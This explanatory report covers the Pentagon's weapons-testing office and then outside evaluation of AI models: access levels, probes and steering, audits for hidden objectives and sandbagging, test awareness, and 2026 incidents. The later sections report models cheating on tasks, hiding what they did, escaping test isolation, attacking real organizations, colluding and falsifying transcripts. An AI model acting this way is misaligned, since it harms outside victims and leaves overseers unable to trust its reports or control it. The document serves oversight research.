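Buyers and review organizations use several safeguards to help protect reviewers' independence. For its Shuttle study, the National Research Council published the members' employers, sought a balance of backgrounds and had a separate group review the report. Since 1997, federal law has required the National Academies to try not to appoint anyone with a relevant conflict of interest, unless the conflict is unavoidable and the Academies disclose it publicly. Other safeguards include NASA's joint approval of board members and the Aerospace Corporation's policy of not making products.

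Disclosing panel members' interests lets readers discount a biased opinion, and balancing the membership sets one interest against another, but neither does much about interests that all the members share. A panel of aerospace veterans from rival companies may still agree too easily that a program needs more engineers, time and money. Excluding everyone with industry ties would probably be worse, because the remaining members might have to take the contractor's explanations on trust.

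### The Pentagon's test office

Congress tried to protect one verifier by law. In 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun failed tests, it created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The military services have their own test teams, and the office oversees major tests. Its work is mainly validation because it judges whether weapons will be useful in combat.

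On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cited an internal review that had found redundant and nonessential functions, and it projected savings of more than $300 million a year. It limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, ended contractor support within seven days and placed the senior executives on leave. Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, became acting director, so an official from one of the services was now overseeing the services' tests.

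Counts of the original staff differ. According to Military Times, the office had 126 authorized civilian positions, but a defense official cited in its *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted only 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. By these counts, the order eliminated 76% of the authorized civilian positions but about half of the actual staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 civilian positions that existed before the cuts, broken down by area of work.

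| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office oversaw 265 weapon programs in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. Some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. According to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025), it stopped overseeing operational tests of the Army's new XM7 rifle, although trouble with an earlier rifle was one reason Congress had created the office. Even with the shorter list, the office had about 3.8 programs per civilian position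 in January 2026, up from 3.0 before the cuts.

Ending the contractor support also cut the staff off from test data for about two months, because the Institute for Defense Analyses managed it. The office lost its senior deputies too. They had ranked roughly with two-star generals when dealing with the services, and more junior officials took over their roles.

Staff told GAO that they now had too many programs, or programs outside their expertise, and that weapons with undocumented shortcomings were more likely to reach troops. The staff have an interest in a larger office, and nobody has confirmed a case in which a serious fault went undetected because of the cuts. GAO found that the changes had also streamlined some processes. But the staff's account fits the figures. By May 2026 the department had not provided any analysis to justify the reorganization, according to a letter published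 by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

Warren called the order dangerous, and Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called it "reckless and damaging". According to sources cited in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025), the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defense project, partly triggered the cuts. The memo does not mention Golden Dome. If the sources were right, the buyer weakened its verifier partly because of a project the verifier planned to examine.

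Congress responded by requiring the Secretary to request enough money each year for the office to carry out its legal duties. It also asked the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing, but the office missed that deadline.

In the summer of 2026, the Pentagon removed 25 years of the office's unclassified reports from public access, according to OECD's *Pentagon Removes Public Access to Weapons Testing Reports Over AI-Driven Security Risks* (2026). Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that an official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities from them. That is a plausible reason to withhold future reports, but adversaries had years to copy the old ones. POGO, a watchdog group, has republished the removed reports.

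The office still has firmer legal standing than outside evaluators of AI models, who often rely on the developer's goodwill. But the law that set the office's duties did not guarantee it the staff to perform them. GAO has suggested that Congress consider whether the director needs more authority over staffing.

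## Access for outside evaluators of AI models

A government that pays for a rocket can write the verifier's access into the contract. Most AI models have no such buyer, because developers build them with their own money and sell access to millions of customers. An outside evaluator therefore usually sees a new model before release only if the developer agrees.

Three organizations do much of the outside evaluation of AI models. METR, a nonprofit, measures how well models carry out long, general-purpose tasks. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026).

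### How an evaluation runs

The developer and the evaluator normally sign a contract written for that particular evaluation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

The developer then lets the evaluator send prompts to the model and read the replies. The evaluator often also sees the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. The developer may add some background, though not always in a form the evaluator can check. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own internal results. This was better than no statement, but METR could not check it. The results usually appear in the developer's "system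 card", the report it publishes with a new model, and sometimes in a separate report by the evaluator.

Outside evaluators get little time with AI models. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). By comparison, the Energy Department's Tiger Team had four weeks on site at one small California test center. With three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat tests that went wrong.

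Which version of a model evaluators test also matters. Developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, so an evaluator who starts early may test something rather different from what the public gets, and one who starts late has too little time. The Milstar satellite was lost after several competent checks of software that did not contain the values used in flight. A short second test of the final model would reduce this risk, but it would take a few days just before release, when developers are most reluctant to give evaluators time.

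Evaluators also need a version of the model without its safeguards. If a model refuses to explain how to attack a power grid, a tester can't tell whether it could have explained it. Testers can find out by using a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse.

Government institutes have sometimes received more access than this. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses.

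### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. To define it, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access in January 2026 and matched them to three standards in the Code: best practice, the state of the art, and anything more innovative. Each level includes everything in the one before. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

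| Level | Access to the model | Information | What an evaluator could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Prompts and replies, chain of thought, helpful-only and earlier versions, filters on or off | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), broad topics in the training data, list of safeguards, assertions about internal tests | Ask an unfiltered model to break into a practice network, and read its reasoning when it fails |
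| AL2 (grey-box) | Word probabilities, sampling settings, filter responses, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Tool settings, detailed account of the developer's test methods | Train the model briefly on solved hacking exercises to see whether its score jumps |
| AL3 (white-box) | Internal activations and gradients, direct access to the filters, fine-tuning with a custom objective | Full internal test reports, detailed breakdown of the training data | Check whether the model internally registers that it is being tested, suppress that signal and repeat the test |

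Evaluators get at least 20 business days under AL1 and AL2, and more under AL3. Even the lowest level therefore gives them more time than Apollo and the UK institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The labels do not yet have a fixed meaning. Hurel and colleagues borrowed them four months later but moved the raw chain of thought and the system prompt up to AL2, so an evaluator promised "AL1 access" would have to ask which definition applies.

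Word probabilities sound like a minor addition, but they can save a great deal of testing. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who can only sample replies needs about 30,000 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing it:

1 − 0.9999³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

An evaluator with access to a model's output probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular answer in a single pass, but only for wording the evaluator thought to check.

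### Reading, steering and retraining a model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them through many layers. Its weights stay fixed after training, and it computes temporary numbers, called activations, for each piece of text. White-box methods read or change the weights or activations.

To read activations, a researcher can build a "probe". The researcher first collects prompts that look like tests and similar prompts that look like ordinary use, then records the activations, *h*, for each. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *v*:

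*v* = average *h* on test-like prompts − average *h* on ordinary prompts

For a new prompt, the probe multiplies *h* and *v* number by number and adds the results. A high total suggests that the model is representing the situation as a test, even if it doesn't write that it is being tested.

Steering uses the same direction to change the model's behavior. While the model runs, the researcher subtracts some multiple of *v* from its activations:

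new *h* = *h* − α × *v*

The size of α sets the strength of the change. If the model behaves worse with a weaker "this is a test" signal, its good behavior in testing may have depended partly on that signal.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through ordinary training on a small, chosen set of examples. Evaluators use it mainly to bring out abilities that a model has but does not show. It needs less access than the other two, since a developer can run the training on its own servers with examples the evaluator supplies.

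### Experiments with planted flaws

Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that evaluators need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. Evaluators can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, they choose those inputs based on their own expectations, and they can mistake the cause of a behavior when they rely on outputs alone. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how much more an evaluator would find with deeper access.

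The best-known experiment on how access affects an audit is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. In a test similar to defect seeding, the researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim. The model was to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would reward, including odd habits such as putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not.

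This is suggestive, but four teams are very few. If one team was bound to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. The three successful teams also had both the training data and the model's activations. The training data included documents describing the graders' supposed biases, so a team that searched the data could find strong clues without looking inside the model. The experiment may therefore support giving evaluators training data as much as it supports giving them activations. It also did not measure false alarms, because every team examined a flawed model.

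*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with planted behaviors that they do not disclose when asked. An AI agent investigating these models benefited from some white-box tools but did best with tools that only prompted the model. People might use interpretability tools better than the agent did, but the result is still evidence against assuming that white-box access automatically improves an evaluation.

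Researchers at the UK institute and elsewhere tested for false alarms more directly in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. One group prepared five models, only some of which sandbagged, and a second group could not reliably identify which ones did. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbaggers' full performance. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score after fine-tuning did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

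False alarms matter more when real flaws are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 models have a hidden aim, and a method flags 90% of those but also 10% of the sound ones. It would flag 4.5 flawed models and 9.5 sound ones on average, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. A developer that had to delay a release for each false alarm would soon stop cooperating.

### Models that recognize a test

The more recent argument for deeper access concerns models that can detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, reports that the reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta has included speculation that they were in a test.

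In a joint project, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it took "covert actions", such as secretly withholding information.

| Change to the model's reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| Removed remarks about being in a test | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Inserted such remarks | 24.5% | 18.6% |

The two rows evidently come from different conditions, since their starting rates differ, but in both the model behaved better when its reasoning mentioned a test. The experiment required editing the chain of thought, which evaluators with ordinary access cannot do, but it did not require activations. It therefore supports giving evaluators more access than they usually get, though not necessarily full white-box access.

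Anthropic's own tests provide evidence for the full kind of access. Using probes and a tool that translates activations into words, Anthropic found signs of unspoken test awareness in its Mythos Preview model in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned that it might be in a test in only 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the relevant internal signals in that model and in Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehavior increased somewhat.

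Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume that test awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. This is a stronger claim than the figures support, but the assumption is probably a sensible precaution. Apollo also proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what a developer's own staff used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. This seems more practical than a fixed list of techniques, because it would cover new techniques as developers learn them.

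White-box methods still have serious limits. The 6.5% can't be checked against an independent record of what the model actually registers, because nobody has one. A probe may respond to some other difference between the two sets of prompts, such as neater formatting. It also detects only the concept it was built to detect, so a clean result can't show that a model has no hidden aims. Steering with a strong push on the activations may produce behavior that would never occur in normal use. Most of the evidence comes from open models or from developers' own staff. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model.

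### Theft, secrets and cost

Developers have reasons to be careful. The weights of a leading model are a single digital file or set of files worth an enormous amount, and a thief could run them without any of the developer's safeguards. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, sorted the dangers of outside access into seven kinds:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities from what an evaluator can observe
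- tampering with the model
- discovery of ways around its safeguards
- accidental leaks
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the work has ended.

Even partial access can reveal a lot about a model. For example, researchers have worked out details of a model's internal size from word probabilities alone. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Findings are sensitive, since a list of successful ways around a filter would help an attacker and embarrass the developer. Longer evaluations also take up employees' time and can delay a release.

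The proposed safeguards mostly come from other industries. The simplest is to keep the weights on the developer's servers and let the evaluator send requests for particular measurements, such as the activations for a given prompt. Developers can also record everything an evaluator does, issue accounts that expire automatically, and divide the work so that nobody sees all of it. For the most sensitive material, evaluators can work in a secure room on the developer's premises. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean teams", whose members see the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict.

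Confidential computing goes further by placing both the evaluator's tests and the developer's model in a sealed part of a computer chip, which encrypts what it holds so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Only the agreed results come out. This also protects the evaluator, because the developer cannot see the test questions and train a model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues.

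The third answer is to stage access, so that a minor update might get AL1, a large jump in capability AL2, and a model whose release depends on the results AL3. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within developers' reach already, which is plausible because each element of it has some precedent. They are less convincing when they suggest that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks because companies already volunteer for outside assessments. Those assessments were limited, so they are weak evidence of what companies would accept if evaluators asked for activations.

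### How much confidence an audit can give

The access levels describe what the evaluator receives. In the same month, Brundage and colleagues proposed a separate scale for how much anyone may conclude from the evaluation. Its AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, cover the whole company as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Work involved | Example of a conclusion | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
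|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks of black-box tests and selected documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months of grey-box tests, internal records and staff interviews | The auditor repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and secret training runs | $1 million or more |
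| AAL-3 (high) | Years of white-box access and monitoring, with authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous checks that assume the company may be cheating, with surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | The company has kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even if it tried to evade it | Wholly new tricks, or chips altered before delivery | Several million dollars a year |

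The best current assessments reach AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if heavy investment began soon. Money seems unlikely to be the main obstacle, since by these estimates even the highest level would cost a leading developer a small fraction of what it spends on building models.

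The company-wide approach is meant to address several ways a truthful report on one model can mislead. A developer may submit its safest model for testing while running a riskier one internally. It may later connect the tested model to new tools or loosen a filter. Parts that are safe separately may combine into an unsafe agent. The public product may be well protected while the model's weights are stored on a poorly guarded server. From AAL-2 upward, auditors would confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use.

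Higher levels would also cover training runs as well as finished models. The paper's listed authors include two researchers from Apollo and three from METR, although listing does not mean that each endorses every claim. A training run can create risks before anyone has a product to test, since the company may put the new model to work internally or lose it to a thief. Auditors would review major runs as they happened and use "compute accounting" to look for hidden ones. In a hypothetical month, a company with 100,000 chips has about 72 million chip-hours available:

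- Declared training: 40 million
- Serving customers: 25 million
- Other research: 4 million
- Unexplained: 3 million

If a major new model needed 10 million chip-hours, one month's gap would be too small to hide it, but four such months would be enough. The method depends on honest records of how many chips the company has and how they are used, and Brundage and colleagues concede that at lower levels auditors would have to take these records on trust.

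Under the proposal, a refusal to provide information would also count against the company unless it gives a good reason, as in financial auditing. An evaluator that relies on the developer's goodwill can hardly hold a refusal against it now, because the developer could decline to invite the evaluator back. Paying the evaluator the same fee whatever the result doesn't solve the problem, since it may still want the next contract. Staffing is also difficult, because many of the people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. The proposal would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit and require others to disclose theirs.

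Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that could carry out, or benefit from, the audits it recommends. That doesn't make the recommendations wrong. Some of the same people also wrote the access-level paper, and AVERI worked on Apollo's, so agreement among the three papers is weaker support than it appears.

### What is required and what is voluntary

The EU has gone furthest toward requiring access for outside evaluators. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. One way to meet that duty is to follow the Code of Practice, whose signatories commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. "Appropriate" access is open to interpretation, so a company and its evaluator can still disagree about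 access to activations or fine-tuning, and the Code's wording alone may not settle the disagreement.

American arrangements are looser. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine powerful models before release, which Fortune (2026) described as a voluntary collaboration with developers. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reported that the signed version allows 30 days for the review, down from 90 in an earlier draft, after industry objected. That is still several times longer than Apollo had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

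On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On December 3, they agreed that each company would form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, 2027. Each will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

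The AI labs' commitments to hire auditors set no date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out on December 6 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The published deadlines also don't specify how much access auditors must have. A company could meet the December deadline with an auditor that reads its policies and never examines a model, much as the safety staff at Johnson Space Center once offered to check Shuttle programmers' procedures without evaluating their software.

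Three proposals in Congress would legally require the access that AI developers now give outside evaluators voluntarily. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organizations. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before developers used them internally or released them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

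That would be the closest AI equivalent to the engineers who work beside Air Force launch contractors. Evaluators would not have to wait for an invitation, and they could see models that the public never sees. But they would face the familiar pressures of working every day among the people they check, and the government would have to find enough experts whom AI companies had not already hired.

The bill's three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on November 19. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promised civil penalties for violations, and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency power to halt a model, but Hashim and colleagues note that most other measures would not take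 effect for 18 months.

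## What outside evaluations of AI agents have caught and missed

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model, about two weeks before its release in July 2026. METR could send prompts to the final version and to a version without safeguards, and could read the model's raw chain of thought (METR, 2026). OpenAI also supplied a setup guide and answered a questionnaire.

METR set out to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Under the method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals first attempt most of the tasks so that METR knows how long they take. The AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

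P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. If *k* is 1, a task four times as long as *h* has a 20% chance.

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run with the same agent software, either by exploiting bugs in the tests or by using forbidden methods. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted those attempts, which made the measurement nearly useless.

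| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust, but still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research and would not fully automate AI research. METR said it based this main conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so its own tests did little to support it.

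METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had told it about incidents in which the model cheated or concealed what it had done. METR reasoned that a company able to catch these would probably catch something worse. But it warned that a later model that seemed better behaved might only have become better at avoiding detection. An outsider could not rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems.

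OpenAI already knew about much of this behavior and described it in its own system card, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR independently confirmed the behavior and showed that it could change a headline figure more than twentyfold. Because METR tested the final version, its findings could have affected OpenAI's decision to release the model on July 9, but probably not the model itself.

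METR had relied on OpenAI in a similar way for GPT-5 a year earlier. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" had made it more confident that the test results were not misleading. Evaluators need such answers because they can't see how the developer trained the model, and reading the model's reasoning would prove little if the developer had trained it to make that reasoning look innocent.

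Giving an evaluator more access doesn't always give the public more to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. As with NASA's redacted review of the Orion heat shield, readers mostly have to trust the reviewers.

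### Tests that agents outgrow

Even when models didn't cheat, METR's tasks had become too short to measure the best ones. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. By February, METR (2026) called the larger set "now nearly saturated", and in May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

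On only 31 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 50% could score anywhere from about 32% to 68% by chance. Running each task six times reduces this uncertainty less than it might seem to, because attempts at the same task often have the same result. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt at about a third of the tasks and failed in every attempt at another third.

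METR had added longer tasks by November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach about 270 hours in a year, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. To measure a horizon that long in the same way, METR would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on a single task, and some of them would fail.

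The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

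Buying information about software flaws can make harder security tests expensive. The company EquiStamp was asked to build a test around serious flaws that nobody had published. Its chief executive told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that information about a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Some testers also told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks, while METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon measurement.

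### Work without an answer key

Software can check whether code works but not whether a research plan is good, so METR's November tests included some tasks that are hard to score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to judge. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America reported. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

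Researchers have begun to measure this kind of judgment directly. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked in *TASTE* whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, and *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems' taste in experiments with that of human experts. Such tests usually have to treat experts' opinions as the answer key, so their scores mean less where experts disagree.

Automatic scoring can also make agents look better than they are. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, which are closer to most real jobs.

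Agents produce far more text than people can read, so evaluators can't simply go back to human judges. Evaluators often use other models to read the text, including in investigations where judgment matters most.

### Evaluation awareness and clean results

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes a clean result harder to interpret. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The rates alone don't show whether the newer model recognized fewer tests or recognized as many but mentioned it less often.

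Suppose an evaluator runs 300 tests for some kind of misbehavior and finds none. Suppose also that the model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, so only the tests it doesn't recognize are informative. The table shows the highest rate of misbehavior in ordinary use that is consistent with this result at 95% confidence.

| Share of tests the model recognizes | Informative tests | Highest plausible rate of misbehavior |
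|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 1.0% |
| 16% | 252 | 1.2% |
| 43% | 171 | 1.7% |
| 90% | 30 | 9.5% |

At the rates Apollo measured, a clean result loses only some of its value. But a model may recognize many more tests than it mentions. Anthropic's internal measurements of Mythos Preview suggested this, and Apollo notes that a later Anthropic study found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time. Tests for the worst behavior tend to look the most contrived, so models may recognize them most often, and the true figure for those tests could be closer to the bottom row.

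### Tests that reached real systems

The opposite mistake, treating the real world as a test, caused damage in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during hacking exercises built by Irregular, an outside partner. The instructions described a fictional target and stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online.

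Neither company had noticed the three cases before Anthropic began looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Anthropic found them the next day, and the earliest dated from April. The two victims Anthropic had reached had not detected anything either.

That search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR to review. Without that review, the case might have gone unnoticed for longer. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

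In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In September, it conceded that it had relied too much on the models' own account. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence it had seen during that run, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly labeled the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

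The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 mentioned more often that it might be real, but its actions hardly changed. It gave up the original plan only when a message stated that the system was live. This is good evidence that the simulation explanation did not fully account for the model's behavior. The replays don't show what else did, and Anthropic found no single root cause in the model's training data. The analysis also relied heavily on AI graders whose output staff could not check in full.

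Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included an exercise that couldn't be solved within its limits and that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic has since added one and set stricter requirements for partners that test models without safeguards. It also found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

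According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The institute was testing a version without cyber safeguards and had deliberately given it internet access, so a misconfigured connection did not cause the incident. Anthropic had disclosed its own Mythos 5 incident five days earlier, so the institute found a new case of a problem the developer already knew about. Anthropic promised to analyze the transcripts.

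OpenAI's incident was much larger. In July its agents escaped from an isolated hacking test through an unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was not aware of the attack while it was happening. The attack began on July 11, 15 days after METR had cited OpenAI's monitoring as a reason for reassurance. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models in the hacking test. METR's runs had been independent of one another, so they could hardly have shown what agents would do together.

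OpenAI then invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The test setup contributed to this, because many agents had accidentally impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer.

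The investigators had six days on site. OpenAI had planned on two, but it invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. They received more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, far too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as "often-unreliable". The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, so the investigators had to worry about altered records as well as the omissions that concern any verifier who relies on a contractor's records.

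OpenAI chose the dates the evaluation covered and could redact any non-public information, although METR reported no important redactions beyond those it described. The evaluation did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. METR took no payment and stands by its findings, but acknowledged weighing the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside evaluators.

Both companies' incidents happened during testing, which weakens the case for concentrating outside evaluations in the weeks before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued afterwards that a capable misaligned model would do harm during training or internal tests.

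### Who found what

Very few of the published problems came to light only because of outsiders.

| Problem | Who found it | What outsiders added |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI and METR, each in its own tests | The effect on capability measurements |
| Three Claude break-ins | Anthropic | Nothing before the disclosure |
| Fourth Claude break-in | Anthropic | The request that led Anthropic to the transcripts |
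| Mythos 5's unauthorized actions in the UK test | The UK institute | The incident itself |
| Coordination among OpenAI's agents | Unclear, since OpenAI disclosed it after METR had started work | A detailed reconstruction |

Only the UK institute's case is clearly a discovery by outside evaluators, and even there the developer had seen similar behavior. This doesn't mean that outside evaluators are poor at finding problems, since developers have much more time and data, and some may fix a problem that an outsider reports without publishing it.

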